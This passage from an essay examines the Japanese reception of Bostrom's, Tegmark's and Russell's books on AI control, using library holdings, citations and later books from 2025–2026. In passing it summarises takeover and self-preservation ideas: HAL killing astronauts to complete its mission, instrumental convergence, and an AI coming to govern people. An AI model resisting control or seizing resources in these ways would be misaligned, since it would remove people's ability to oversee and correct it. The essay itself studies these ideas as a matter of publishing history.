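Japanese business leaders kept up their opposition. In 2018 a task force of Keidanren, the country's main business federation, complained about threat theories based on technology that nobody had any prospect of building. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI start-up, warned that discussions modelled on fiction could distract from real risks.

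Hirano wrote his article to defend fiction. He argues that people don't pay to prevent dangers they can't picture, and that stories let them picture one. Borrowing a safeguard from American evidence law, he says a story should be used only where its value as proof outweighs the prejudice it creates. He thinks students in his second-year course on AI and robot law may just memorise the phrase for the exam if they are only told that AI "lacks controllability". He recommends the scene in *RoboCop* in which a prototype security robot malfunctions in a boardroom and shoots a young executive.

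*RoboCop* is a poor example here because its robot is simply broken, and the three authors fear machines that work. Hirano's other example, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is much better. In it, the computer HAL kills astronauts to complete its mission. Hirano notes that critics have explained this as removing an obstacle, as self-defence or as the result of contradictory orders. The first two explanations describe instrumental convergence without naming it.

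Hirano nevertheless missed the argument that would have helped him most, which is Bostrom's argument that any machine able to plan can be expected to preserve itself, even if it has no biological parts. Some AI researchers say that machines will never have a survival instinct. Hirano called this short-sighted because other scientists are working on hybrids of machines and living things.

Ema Arisa, who studies science and society at the University of Tokyo, spent 2014 to 2018 among these researchers and officials. She suggests that her guidebook, *AI shakai no arukikata* ("A traveler's guide to the AI society"; Ema, 2019), could have been called a record of infiltrating the AI community. She describes what each group hopes for and fears from AI, but declines to define the term.

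Her headings spread the subject over several chapters. She puts "Beneficial AI research" among the technical challenges, after fairness, transparency and malicious attacks. The path to general AI is under researchers' dreams, in a part that ends with "Not too late discussions". The heading closest to Russell's concern, "Reward function and machines without common sense", is in the chapter on philosophy and law. She names none of the three authors in her summary or headings. This arrangement suits a guide to communities, but a reader has to assemble the control argument from sections that are far apart.

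### Which books they cited

On superintelligence, Suzuki cited only the 2015 Japanese translation of *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, an American documentary film-maker. It had been on sale for two years when Nikkei published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Japan. Suzuki's suggested introductions to AI include one by Melanie Mitchell, who had criticised Russell in the *New York Times*, but he cited none of the three books in his preface, in either Japanese or English.

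Kurihara cited three works in his article on AI threats. He wrote or co-wrote two of them. The third is the Japanese edition of Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which he cited for the idea that people may upgrade themselves by merging with machines. That idea is closer to Kurzweil's forecast than to anything in Bostrom. Yamakawa cited nothing in his single page.

Hirano quoted Tegmark on page 579, but took the sentence from an article by the American legal scholar Brian Haney, who was citing the English edition of *Life 3.0*. Tegmark wrote that nobody knows what will happen if people succeed in building human-level AI. Hirano used this to argue that waiting for general AI to arrive would mean improvising safety measures once it did. The quotation supports caution, but not the claim that a competent machine with the wrong goal is dangerous.

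The clearest use of Bostrom is in an English paper, Misaki Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, which uses Aristotle's political theory to analyse two scenarios from Bostrom's control problem. Inoue gives an unusual explanation of instrumental convergence, arguing that because people are unpredictable, an advanced machine would try to control them in order to reach its goals and would end up governing them. Inoue signs as an independent researcher and lists no university or country, so only the name suggests a link with Japan. No work in Japanese from 2025 or 2026 was found that returns to Bostrom or Russell.

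Bostrom's argument was therefore used the most, but only because of one paper, which may not be Japanese. Nishigaki wrote at greater length about what a machine can want, but he was arguing against Kurzweil. Yamakawa argued only briefly, and against alignment research in general. No Japanese scholar was found who discussed Russell's assistance game, although Russell designed it for AI researchers and it is directly relevant to Kurihara's rule that a machine must never change its purpose.

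## Did the three books get less attention than earlier singularity books?

They may have, but the available numbers don't establish it. One Japanese introduction to AI from 2015 is in 604 university and research libraries, but no matching count was found for the Japanese edition of *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* or *Human Compatible*. The only comparison between that introduction and any of the three translations is a sample of 14 public libraries, of which 12 hold *Superintelligence* and 11 hold the introduction. News searches for those two books found no sales figures.

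### Which books to compare

This section compares the three books with five singularity books that were on sale in Japanese before November 2017, when Nikkei released Bostrom's book. Two of the five are by Japanese authors and the other three are translations.

Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo researcher who chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, published *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will AI surpass humans?") in March 2015. In its notice for the book, the publisher, Kadokawa, promised that one of the country's top researchers would explain deep learning, the technique behind the AI boom of those years. The notice closes with the questions of what intelligence is and what a human being is, and doesn't mention the singularity. The book belongs in the group because of the question in its title, but judging by the notice, it is mainly an introduction to a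 technology.

Kobayashi Masakazu's *AIの衝撃* ("The impact of AI") came out in the same month as a Kodansha pocket paperback. Its subtitle asks whether AI is humanity's enemy, so alarm was already on sale from a Japanese author well before Bostrom's translation. (This is a different Kobayashi from the co-author of *AI Shinsei*.)

The oldest of the translated books is Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which the philosopher Suzuki cited on superintelligence, followed in 2015. In February 2016, NTT Publishing published *The Technological Singularity* by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Its Japanese subtitle means "from artificial intelligence to superintelligence", so the word 超知能 ("superintelligence") appeared on a Japanese cover 21 months before Bostrom's book came out in Japan.

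Two later books by Japanese authors are useful for comparison. In November 2018, the technology journalist Kozaki Yoji published *シンギュラリティ* ("Singularity"), an illustrated introduction of 190 pages. Kozaki opens by placing the singularity in 2045 and soon asks whether paradise or ruin will follow. The book came out a year after the Japanese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though it is easy to mistake for one of the earlier singularity books. Taira Kazuhiro's *悪のAI論* ("Evil AI"), a pocket paperback with a subtitle about how far AI already controls the reader, followed in February 2019.

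The table shows how many libraries own each book. "University libraries" are those in CiNii. The northern public libraries are those of Hokkaido, the city of Sapporo and the six prefectures of Tohoku. The central ones are those of Toyama, Ishikawa, Fukui, Gifu, Aichi and the city of Nagoya.

| Book | Origin | On sale in Japanese | University libraries | Northern public libraries (of 8) | Central public libraries (of 6) |
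|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuo | Japanese | March 2015 | 604 | 5 | 6 |
| Kobayashi | Japanese | March 2015 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Kurzweil | translated | by November 2015 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Barrat | translated | 2015 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Shanahan | translated | February 2016 | no figure | no figure | 5 |
| Bostrom | translated | November 2017 | no figure | 6 | 6 |
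| Tegmark | translated | date not confirmed | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Russell | translated | April 2021 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Kozaki (yardstick) | Japanese | November 2018 | 219 | 8 | no figure |
| Taira (yardstick) | Japanese | February 2019 | 72 | no figure | no figure |

Three web searches for a CiNii count of Bostrom's translation found nothing, as did one each for Tegmark's and Kobayashi's books. The counts for Russell, Shanahan and Kurzweil are missing because they were not searched for. CiNii is open to the public and probably has the missing numbers, so a reader could fill in much of that column in about an hour.

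### University libraries

CiNii listed Matsuo's book at 604 libraries in November 2025 and Kozaki's at 219 in May 2026, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. But Matsuo's book had been out for more than ten and a half years and Kozaki's for only seven and a half. Dividing by age gives roughly 57 libraries a year for Matsuo's book and 29 for Kozaki's, or 1.9 to 1. This overcorrects, because libraries buy most of their copies of a book while it is new, so the fair ratio is probably somewhere between 1.9 and 2.8 to 1.

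Matsuo's book is therefore in far more libraries than even a Japanese introduction titled simply "Singularity". CiNii lists Taira's warning about AI at only 72 libraries, less than an eighth of Matsuo's total. Because the totals for Japanese authors vary so widely, the result of any comparison depends heavily on which book one picks. If the translation of Bostrom's book were in 200 libraries, it would be far behind Matsuo's book, about level with Kozaki's and well ahead of Taira's. Someone who compares Bostrom only with Matsuo will see a large gap, but Matsuo's book was unusually successful.

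CiNii lists the 2016 English paperback of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in 22 libraries and the 2018 English paperback of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 18. The catalogue counts each edition separately, so these numbers don't include the English hardbacks. Comparing them with Matsuo's 604 would be seriously misleading, because most Japanese students would look for a Japanese edition. The English copies do show that a count of the translations alone would miss some of the books' Japanese readers, especially scholars. Still, adding 22 libraries wouldn't close a gap of several hundred, if there is one.

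Library counts have other weaknesses as a measure of readership. A library with one unread copy counts the same as one with five worn-out copies. CiNii's list for Kozaki includes a specialist branch of the University of Tsukuba's library, which suggests that a large university can appear more than once. It also includes an information centre for agricultural research, which has few general readers. Librarians may not have chosen every copy. Hitotsubashi University, for example, keeps Kobayashi's pocket book in a memorial collection named after an eightieth birthday, so it may well have been a gift.

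Library counts can also fall. CiNii listed Tegmark's English paperback at 19 libraries in 2024 and at 18 in April 2026. One library may have discarded its copy or corrected its records. Older books have had longer to collect holdings, but also longer to lose them. Librarians eventually discard books like a 2015 title on deep learning, so Matsuo's total is more impressive for having lasted a decade.

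People often assume that university libraries prefer serious hardbacks to cheap introductions. If they do, the bias favours Bostrom, whose translation has 717 pages, a bibliography and an index, and works against a pocket paperback like Kobayashi's. A low count for Bostrom would then be strong evidence of a small readership, stronger than a high count would be of a large one. Taira's count of 72 fits that preference, but Kozaki's 219 doesn't fit it very well, since his book is short and full of pictures and has a single page of references.

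### Public libraries

The gap disappears in the public libraries. The National Diet Library's search service lists prefectural and city libraries that own a book. In the two regions, it lists 12 of the 14 for Bostrom's translation (all except Iwate and Yamagata) and 11 for Matsuo's book (all except Aomori, Iwate and Fukushima).

Ten of the 14 libraries own both books and one owns neither. Of the other three, Aomori and Fukushima have only Bostrom's book, and Yamagata has only Matsuo's. That puts Bostrom ahead by 12 libraries to 11, which is in practice a tie. The libraries are also from only two regions, which don't include Tokyo or Osaka.

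A tie here is also weaker evidence of equal popularity than it looks. A prefectural library serves a whole prefecture and buys widely, so it has a good chance of holding a well-publicised book from a major publisher, whether the book sold five thousand copies or two hundred thousand. Once nearly every library has a book, the measure can't reflect any further demand. The number of copies in each library, or the length of the waiting list, would be much better evidence of demand.

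All eight northern libraries own Kozaki's introduction, including Iwate, which has neither of the other two, but only five own Matsuo's. In CiNii, nearly three times as many libraries hold Matsuo's book as Kozaki's. The two measures can't both be good guides to how many people read these books. The public-library figures deserve less weight because they come from so few institutions, but they do rule out one version of the common view, that public librarians in these regions overlooked Bostrom.

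### Sales, printings and formats

Sales figures would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but none turned up. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because Japanese publishers usually announce how many copies they have printed, not how many they have sold, and bookshops can return much of what they don't sell. Publishers also tend to announce a total only when it is large enough to advertise. Still, the lack of a figure for Bostrom's translation is poor evidence that it sold badly, since the news search found none for Matsuo's book either, and that book was plainly a success.

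The CiNii entry for Matsuo's book records an editorial credit to Chukei Shuppan that some printings lack, so Kadokawa printed the book at least twice. The entry doesn't give the number of copies in each printing, which the cataloguers had no reason to record. Nikkei may also have reprinted Bostrom's book without the catalogue showing it, because cataloguers normally note a new printing only if something in it has changed.

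The National Diet Library also lists the forms in which each book exists. It has Matsuo's on paper, in digital form and on recording media, Kozaki's on paper and in digital form, and Bostrom's and Shanahan's only on paper. Recordings of books like this are often made for people who can't read print, and if this one was, somebody thought Matsuo's book worth the considerable effort of recording it. This slightly supports the common view. Bostrom's translation may still have had an e-book edition that the library has no entry for.

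In September 2025, nearly eight years after Bostrom's book first came out in Japanese, Nikkei's publishing company reissued it in two volumes of 435 and 407 pages. Each costs 2,500 yen before tax, so the complete book costs 5,000 yen, 79 per cent more than in 2017. The publisher presumably expected people to pay that much, but far more people were using AI by 2025, so the reissue doesn't show how well the book sold in 2017. It will also complicate any future count of libraries that hold the book, because some will buy the new edition instead.

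### Prizes and lists

Matsuo is the only author in the comparison for whom prizes turned up. His profile, in slides for Japan's Small and Medium Enterprise Agency, lists the Okawa Publishing Prize for 2015 and a judges' prize in a business-book award for 2016. The profile doesn't name the winning book, but the dates fit *人工知能は人間を超えるか*. Matsuo gave the slides the same title, so officials who hadn't read the book could still have come across its question in a meeting. The profile also lists him as a member of advisory panels for the economy, labour and communications ministries, the Cabinet Office and the financial regulator. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell are not known to have had a comparable platform in Japan.

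Some of the attention to Matsuo's book is hard to separate from attention to Matsuo himself. The business readers who gave it a prize may also have wanted an explanation of deep learning rather than a book about the singularity.

None of the three translations is among the 30 best humanities books of the year that readers chose for the bookshop chain Kinokuniya's 2020 award. But only books that went on sale between December 2018 and November 2019 were eligible. Bostrom's translation came out more than a year before that period and Russell's came out after it, so their absence doesn't show a lack of attention. The absence of Tegmark's can't be interpreted without a confirmed publication date.

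If Kinokuniya used the same eligibility window every year, Bostrom's book was eligible for the 2018 award and Russell's for the 2022 award, so those are the lists to check. In 2019 the chain collected readers' votes from 1 November to 10 December. If the 2017 timetable was similar, Bostrom's book was at a disadvantage, because readers had only a few weeks to finish its 717 pages. The award is also for books on subjects such as philosophy, history and society, while the National Diet Library classes both books under artificial intelligence. That might not have excluded them, since the 2020 list includes Carlo Rovelli's book on the physics of time and Armand Marie Leroi's on Aristotle's biology, which Misuzu, Russell's Japanese publisher, published.

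### A famous idea and a famous book

Much of the common view may rest on the fame of the word "singularity" rather than on how many people read the books about it. In Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), Nito Fumi of the advertising company Dentsu asked how many people two years earlier would have reacted to the number 2045. Nito thought the proportion who would react had probably risen rapidly over the past year or so. Until then, the idea had come up in Japan mainly among researchers, engineers and people with links to Silicon Valley, though it had strongly influenced the 30-year plan that the technology company SoftBank published in 2010.

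Nito cited no survey to support this impression. If it is right, the date became widely known in Japan about nine years after Kurzweil published his book in English. People could learn the date from magazines, or from events like the "Tokyo Singularity Summit" that the Japanese edition of *Wired* held in September 2015, without reading a book by Kurzweil or anyone else. No sales or library figures are available to show how many people read Kurzweil's Japanese editions. Because his book is the clearest example of an earlier singularity book, the missing figures leave a serious gap in the case for the common view.

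The same caution applies to recent interest in AI risk. Mizutani Kyohei (2026), a former technical consultant at Google, wrote in Nikkei's online book magazine that he had thought of human extinction through AI as something like a conspiracy theory. Then he read *超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する* ("If we build superintelligent AI, humanity will die out"), a recent book published by Hayakawa, and was shocked to find that he couldn't refute it. He posted his thoughts on X in late October 2026, and the post had passed 2.1 million impressions by early December. An impression means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the figure can't be compared with library holdings or sales. It does show that a warning close to Bostrom's can reach a large Japanese audience through one reader's post, even if few of them read the book.

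### Translations and books by Japanese authors

All the books with large library counts are by Japanese authors. Matsuo's book is an introduction written in Japanese and Bostrom's is a translated argument about danger, so they differ in at least two ways. Even a confirmed gap between them wouldn't show that Japanese readers preferred forecasts of the singularity to warnings about control, because readers might just have preferred Japanese authors.

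Kinokuniya's list gives a rough idea of how translations fare with keen readers. Three of its 30 books are translations: Rovelli's, Leroi's and one by the American psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan. One can't say whether three is low without knowing what share of the eligible books were translations. But with only three on the list, a translated book could miss such a list without having done unusually badly.

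Comparing translations with each other removes this difficulty, and the very limited evidence shows no gap. All six central public libraries own Bostrom's book, and all but Fukui's own Shanahan's. Shanahan's book had some advantages. It appeared during the boom, had "Singularity" as its main title, and was less than half as long as Bostrom's and slightly cheaper. It also had a translation supervised by Dominique Chen, a Tokyo-born researcher and entrepreneur who had appeared regularly on a programme of the public broadcaster NHK. None of this put Shanahan's book ahead in the six libraries, but they buy nearly everything, so their holdings are weak evidence about ordinary readers.

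Figures for Barrat's *Our Final Invention* would be the most informative. It came out in English in October 2013, nine months before *Superintelligence*, and makes much the same case, including the claim that machines would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals. The psychologist Gary Marcus doubted that AI systems of the time had such drives, but thought Barrat was right to raise the question. Barrat interviewed Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, and one American reviewer welcomed the book as a counterweight to Kurzweil's optimism.

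The Japanese edition of Barrat's book went on sale in 2015, the same year as Matsuo's and Kobayashi's books, so Japanese readers had a translated warning at the height of the boom. Comparing its figures with those for Shanahan's book would show how a warning did against a more general book on the singularity, since both were foreign books from roughly the same period. Bostrom's book would allow a comparison between two similar warnings published about two years apart. If Barrat's book had sold as well as Shanahan's and much better than Bostrom's, for example, the subject would be unlikely to explain Bostrom's lower sales, and the date, length or difficulty of his book would be likelier reasons.

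No sales figures, library counts or prizes were found for the Japanese translation of Barrat's book, and Suzuki's 2023 citation is the only mention of it found among the Japanese scholars who wrote about control.

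## What could explain the difference?

No writer seems to have explained in print why Bostrom's, Tegmark's and Russell's books drew less attention in Japan than the earlier singularity books, and the available figures don't confirm that they did. The six explanations here are therefore inferences, though a few people have made claims similar to some of them. The books may have come out at the wrong time, been too long and expensive, or lacked a well-known Japanese supporter. Japanese readers may have been busy with other questions about AI, or may have taken the books for more singularity forecasts. Friendly robots in fiction may also have made the warnings seem foreign.

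Buyers and scholars may need different explanations. A price of 3,850 yen may put off general readers, but it hardly explains why scholars don't cite the book, since they can borrow it from a library. Scholars' low opinion of the singularity could explain the missing citations, but it is unlikely to put off general readers, most of whom don't know about it.

### The books of 2025 and 2026

Two later Japanese releases offer something like a second test. Nikkei reissued the Japanese translation of *Superintelligence* in September 2025. In April 2026 Hayakawa published *超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する*, Sakurai Yuko's translation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The translation came out seven months after the English edition, a much shorter wait than for Bostrom's or Russell's book.

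Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make today's AI, which is by training it rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers that the developers can't interpret, so they can't write a goal into the system or correct a bad one directly. Training also favours systems that pursue goals, because such systems do better at many tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares think the resulting goals will almost certainly differ from what people want. They also think a superintelligence would take the resources people need to live, a step that relies on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Their remedy, a worldwide halt to large-scale work on general AI, is much more drastic than anything in the three earlier books.

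From 2 to 4 October 2026, Hayakawa cut the price of the e-book from 2,640 yen to 99 yen. ASCII.jp's *今だけ99円！急げ！！AI暴走時代の必読書『超知能AIをつくれば人類は滅亡する』限定値引き* (2026) attributed the "emergency" discount to a run of AI incidents and the debate about safety that followed. In its press release, Hayakawa called the book the most talked-about AI book of the moment and said the world was moving just as it describes. This is advertising, and no sales or printing figures were found to support it. A publisher might discount a book this steeply because it is selling fast or because sales have stalled.

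Mizutani Kyohei, whose post on X drew 2.1 million impressions, is a more independent source. His December list of five books on anxiety about AI puts Yudkowsky and Soares's book first and recommends it to anyone who will read only one. He was writing for a magazine in the Nikkei group, which publishes Bostrom, so he had no obvious commercial reason to favour a Hayakawa title. It is unconfirmed whether Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell is among his other four choices. He mentions that the books touch on the distant future and on space, which fits *Life 3.0* but also many other books.

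Kodansha was promoting two more books on the subject that autumn. Its book-review site recommended one on 10 September, promising in the headline that superintelligence will not destroy humanity. The notice has the opposite claim in quotation marks, in nearly the words of Hayakawa's title, so Kodansha was evidently presenting the book as a reply. The author proposes instead to "redesign" civilisation, sets out a strategy for Japan, and looks for principles on which people and general AI could coexist.

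The other book explains general AI. Kodansha's *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ…まもなく始まる「AGI時代」の必読書*, an editor's recommendation of 24 October, addresses people who think AI wiping out humanity is nonsense. The editor begins with a warning at the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September that the most advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The next day a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the race to develop AI leads to extinction. No author's name, sales figure or bibliography turned up for either Kodansha book, so it is unknown whether either cites Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell.

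Nishigaki, who had argued that machines can't have goals of their own, also returned to the subject eight years after *AI Genron* with a book on generative AI. Kodansha presented it as a "third way" between simply welcoming AI and rejecting it.

Readers who doubted the warnings also had a translated book to read. In the same month as Hayakawa's book, Sōshisha published *AI過大評価社会* ("The society that overrates AI"), by the American computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Ide Eisaku reviewed it in the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, on 1 August. He worried about copyright, hackers and jobs, and asked whether an advanced AI might come to rule people. According to the headline, the book gives a clear answer. No newspaper review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was found.

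The *Asahi* also reviewed Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a long critical account of OpenAI. In *「Empire of AI」書評 世界に影響及ぼす業界の実態は* (2026), on the newspaper's book site 好書好日, Takaya Sachi wrote that Hao uses OpenAI to expose the power of the whole AI industry.

Only one of the new books has a published printing figure. Okanohara Daisuke, president of the AI company Preferred Networks, published *ヒトとAI* ("Humans and AI") as an Iwanami shinsho in July 2026. By the time Sakura Osamu reviewed it in the *Asahi* on 31 October, it was in its seventh printing, with a total of 55,000 copies printed.

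| Book | Main concern | On sale in Japanese | Length or price with tax | Attention found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (reissue) | Control of superintelligence | September 2025 | 5,500 yen for two volumes | none |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | April 2026 | 2,640 yen (e-book) | Mizutani's recommendation, ASCII.jp article |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Exaggerated views of AI | April 2026 | 416 pages | *Asahi* review |
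| Hao | Power of AI companies | July 2026 | 600 pages | *Asahi* review |
| Okanohara | What AI can and can't do | July 2026 | 1,034 yen | 55,000 copies printed, *Asahi* review |
| Nishigaki | Generative AI and happiness | by June 2026 | no figure | publisher's own page |
| Kodansha's reply on extinction | Redesigning civilisation | by September 2026 | no figure | publisher's own page |
| Kodansha's book on general AI | The next ten years | by October 2026 | no figure | three celebrity endorsements |

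### Did the books come out at the wrong time?

The Japanese edition of Superintelligence came out in November 2017, at the end of the boom that had begun around 2015. The Japanese edition of Human Compatible came out in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If people buy warnings about AI when AI is in the news, both publishers were unlucky with their timing. Similar warnings should then have done better after 2022, and Superintelligence should have done somewhat better than Human Compatible.

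The reception of Yudkowsky and Soares fits this explanation, but their book differs from *Superintelligence* in more than its date. The English edition has 256 pages, while Bostrom's has about 350. Its title is a blunt threat, and its argument is about the kind of system readers now have on their phones. A Japanese reader who ignored Bostrom in 2017 and bought Yudkowsky and Soares in 2026 might have done so for any of these reasons.

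ChatGPT alone doesn't seem to have been enough either, since the clearest signs of interest date from autumn 2026, nearly four years after its release. Even Mizutani, who works in AI, had given the danger little thought before he read the book. He suspects his post spread because a series of cyberattacks had made people wonder whether AI was more frightening and serious than they had thought. ASCII.jp and Kodansha's editor also connect their books with recent incidents or warnings. Bostrom and Russell may have lacked such alarming events, and a general fashion for AI may not have been much of a substitute.

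Interest in AI clearly didn't collapse between the boom and ChatGPT, though it may have become more practical. This is also a problem for the idea of a lull. In June 2019 the Japanese government announced a plan to train 250,000 people in AI. Around 2020 the director of a state research programme wrote that questions he had expected to face much later had become urgent, because fields such as medicine were adopting the technology so quickly. Many university libraries also acquired Kozaki's *Singularity*.

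The writer and game designer Yamamoto Takamitsu described such a shift in *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.04*, a Japan Science and Technology Agency magazine from around 2020. He complained that since the nineteenth century Japan had repeatedly imported technologies for their uses and forgotten why anyone had wanted them. After the AI boom of the 1980s disappointed its backers, the subject became almost taboo. When the next boom came, people rushed back and took up only the useful parts. If he is right, the boom wasn't a good time for Bostrom's book either, because readers looking for uses have little need of a theory about machines' goals.

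Nikkei's reissue of *Superintelligence* is a better test of whether timing was the main obstacle than any new title, because it has the same argument and publisher as the original, with a later date and a higher price. If timing was the main obstacle, the reissue should have gone through more printings in its first year than the original did in 2018. Nikkei must have both numbers, but neither turned up in public sources.

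### Were they too long and expensive?

With tax, Okanohara's shinsho cost about a third as much as Bostrom's book did in 2017, and just over a quarter as much as Russell's. The figure of 55,000 is for copies printed, not sold, but Iwanami ordered six reprints in less than four months, and publishers don't usually keep reprinting a book that isn't selling. The *Asahi* reviewed it in a weekly column on books that are selling well.

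This shows that a cheap, short book about AI can find a large audience in 2026, though the low price may not be the reason. Okanohara runs one of Japan's best-known AI companies, and his subject is much more comforting than extinction. He stresses qualities that he thinks AI lacks, such as emotions and a personal stake in what happens. Sakura wrote that it was pleasant to see human dignity restored in this way, but he found the last part of the book severe because Okanohara wants to completely rebuild work, education and public institutions.

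A better comparison is Taira's *Evil AI*, a cheap Japanese paperback warning about AI that came out between the translations of Bostrom and Russell. If length and price were the main obstacles for the translations, it should have done well, but few university libraries hold it. The comparison is imperfect, because these libraries may not buy many pocket paperbacks, and the subtitle suggests the book is about AI already in use rather than superintelligence. The number of copies printed would be more useful than the library count.

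The *Asahi* reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's 416-page book and Hao's 600-page book within five weeks of each other, which suggests that editors don't rule out long translations. But newspaper reviewers generally get their copies free and have to finish them by a deadline, so the two reviews aren't evidence of whether ordinary readers will pay for such books.

Mizutani comes closest to stating this explanation in print. After recommending five books, he reassures readers that they needn't finish them all, since many are thick or translated. He was worried that people wouldn't finish the books, but they might well buy them anyway. Nikkei doesn't seem to think a high price would stop people from buying Bostrom's book, because it made the reissue much more expensive. However, the reissue is split into two volumes, so a cautious reader can start for half the money.

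Format could therefore reasonably explain the books' modest sales, but it probably doesn't explain why scholars neglected them. Scholars read long, expensive books as part of their work, and several of those who wrote about superintelligence could have used the English editions.

### Would a Japanese supporter have helped?

A foreign author can't easily appear on Japanese television or sit on a ministry's advisory panel, so someone local has to promote the book there. Matsuo did this for his own book, but nobody prominent seems to have done it for the three translations. Dominique Chen at least lent his name to Shanahan's translation, with no visible effect on the few library holdings available.

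Japanese experts who understood the books' argument did not necessarily want to promote it. Yamakawa would have been an obvious candidate to do so, but he was promoting his own brain-based AI, and he later rejected control as the aim.

Mizutani shows what a supporter can do without being a celebrity. He runs AI at a start-up called Bringout and teaches as a visiting professor. He posted his thoughts mainly for people close to him, especially his wife, and the size of the response surprised him. Some young people told him the post had left them anxious about the future. This troubled him, so he offered the book list as a calmer way into the subject.

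But he thinks people responded because the cyberattacks had already unsettled them. A similar post in 2018 might have reached only a few hundred colleagues. Events also make it easier to recruit supporters, because an expert risks less by endorsing a warning that is already in the news. Kodansha's book on general AI carries endorsements from the brain scientist Mogi Kenichiro, the business writer Yamaguchi Shu and the engineer and politician Anno Takahiro. The publisher obviously expects famous names to sell copies. Without a sales figure, we can't know whether they did, or whether the same three endorsements would have helped Bostrom's 717-page book as much in 2017.

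### Were Japanese readers asking other questions?

Of the facts behind the six explanations, the best documented is that Japanese researchers were discussing other things. The magazine in which Yamamoto Takamitsu wrote belongs to HITE (Human-Information Technology Ecosystem), a research programme that the state funds through JST. HITE's director, Kokuryo Jiro of Keio University, organised it around the word *najimi*, which means growing familiar with something or fitting in with it. He wanted researchers to treat people and machines as partners that develop together, with neither side as master or opponent.

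He thought this would change the questions people ask. In the West, he wrote, debate about employment tends to focus on AI taking jobs. From the standpoint of *najimi*, researchers could study how machines alter the division of labour in a local community and the quality of people's work. He also rejected the choice between "humans must decide" and "leave it to the machine". In his view, people and machines could together form a new kind of agent, and engineers might make machines act on virtue as well as rationality.

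The control problem is hard to state in these terms. Bostrom assumes two parties whose goals may differ and asks whether one could still stop the other, while Kokuryo starts by treating the two as joined. But a machine with the wrong goal can still fit comfortably into daily life, and people would find it harder to remove once they were used to it. Kokuryo didn't assume that harmony would come about by itself, and he called for rules on how people build and use machines and for better public understanding. He didn't explain why a capable machine might resist those rules.

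Jobs still had a large place in the programme. In the same issue, an interviewer asked two labour economists, Yamamoto Isamu of Keio and Kawaguchi Daiji of the University of Tokyo, about a forecast that AI would take over 47 per cent of existing work within 15 years. The Nomura Research Institute had produced a similar estimate of 49 per cent for Japan. Yamamoto traced the alarm to a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, and replied that OECD researchers had put the share nearer 10 per cent. He objected that such forecasts ignored the jobs AI would create, and cited a survey in which people at workplaces that used AI found their work more rewarding. Kawaguchi had found that industrial robots were associated with population growth in the surrounding areas. Both economists were trying to calm readers' fear of unemployment.

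Other people in the programme came much closer to the three books. The legal philosopher Usami Makoto imagined citizens who prefer a parliament whose members appear to make the laws but accept whatever an AI has concluded. He added that people are often relieved to hear that something has already been settled. In this scenario, people lose control without any machine seizing it. Bito Seiji, a hospital doctor in Tokyo, pointed out that a patient who has been through life-prolonging treatment several times is practically a different person from the one who agreed to it. An AI adviser would still present the medically correct answer. Russell faces the same difficulty when he asks how a machine should serve people whose preferences change.

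Neither man mentioned Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell in this discussion, and Russell's translation hadn't come out yet. They had come close to the alignment problem through law and medicine, and their subject was near enough to Russell's that one of his readers could have joined in. So the focus on coexistence gave researchers another way to reach such questions, one that happened not to involve the three books.

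HITE's magazine is also a small sample of Japanese debate, and its editors chose the speakers. Kokuryo was recommending *najimi*, which suggests that not everyone already thought that way.

The framing hasn't changed much since. In June 2026 the business magazine Toyo Keizai ran a series titled "Mass AI unemployment is coming". In one article, Sakuma Hiroaki discussed three recent books and asked whether AI is a threat because it is too powerful or a problem because it is flawed. The article's summary mentions lost jobs and corporate restructuring before the fear that AI will surpass people. Okanohara writes about redesigning society so that people can live with AI, as does Kodansha's reply on extinction. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares found readers in the same year. An interest in jobs and coexistence evidently doesn't stop people from reading warnings about control, at least when the news gives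 them a reason to.

If the framing of the debate decided which books people read, *Life 3.0*, which has a chapter on jobs, should have done clearly better than *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. A CiNii count for its Japanese translation would be a first step in testing this.

### Did the singularity give them a bad name?

Nishigaki and other scholars had rejected the singularity before they could have read much of Bostrom in Japanese. They may have assumed that a book called *Superintelligence* repeated the same ideas, and so not read it. A Japanese scholar dismissing Bostrom in print as a second Kurzweil would prove this, but none turned up. The scholars who reject the singularity mostly don't discuss Bostrom, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with their simply never having opened the book.

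Some of them distrusted more than the singularity. Yamamoto Takamitsu thought even the term "artificial intelligence" stirs up too many fantasies. He admitted it works well in fiction and as a slogan, but preferred "algorithm" for existing systems. Someone with that attitude is unlikely to pick up a book with "transcendent AI and the fate of humanity" on its cover.

Three remarks from 2026 show that warnings of extinction still have a dubious reputation in Japan. One is Mizutani's comparison with a conspiracy theory. ASCII.jp's writer recommended Hayakawa's book but thought its title resembled that of a book of prophecies. Kodansha's editor expected readers to find the idea ridiculous. None of these remarks is about Kurzweil or 2045, so the reputation may come from an association with doomsday literature in general. Mizutani also stopped seeing the warnings as dubious after reading the book.

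If the singularity had put buyers off, books with "Singularity" in the title should have lost sales first, but Kozaki's sold respectably a year after Bostrom's came out. Association with a popular subject may even have helped sell a few copies of *Superintelligence*.

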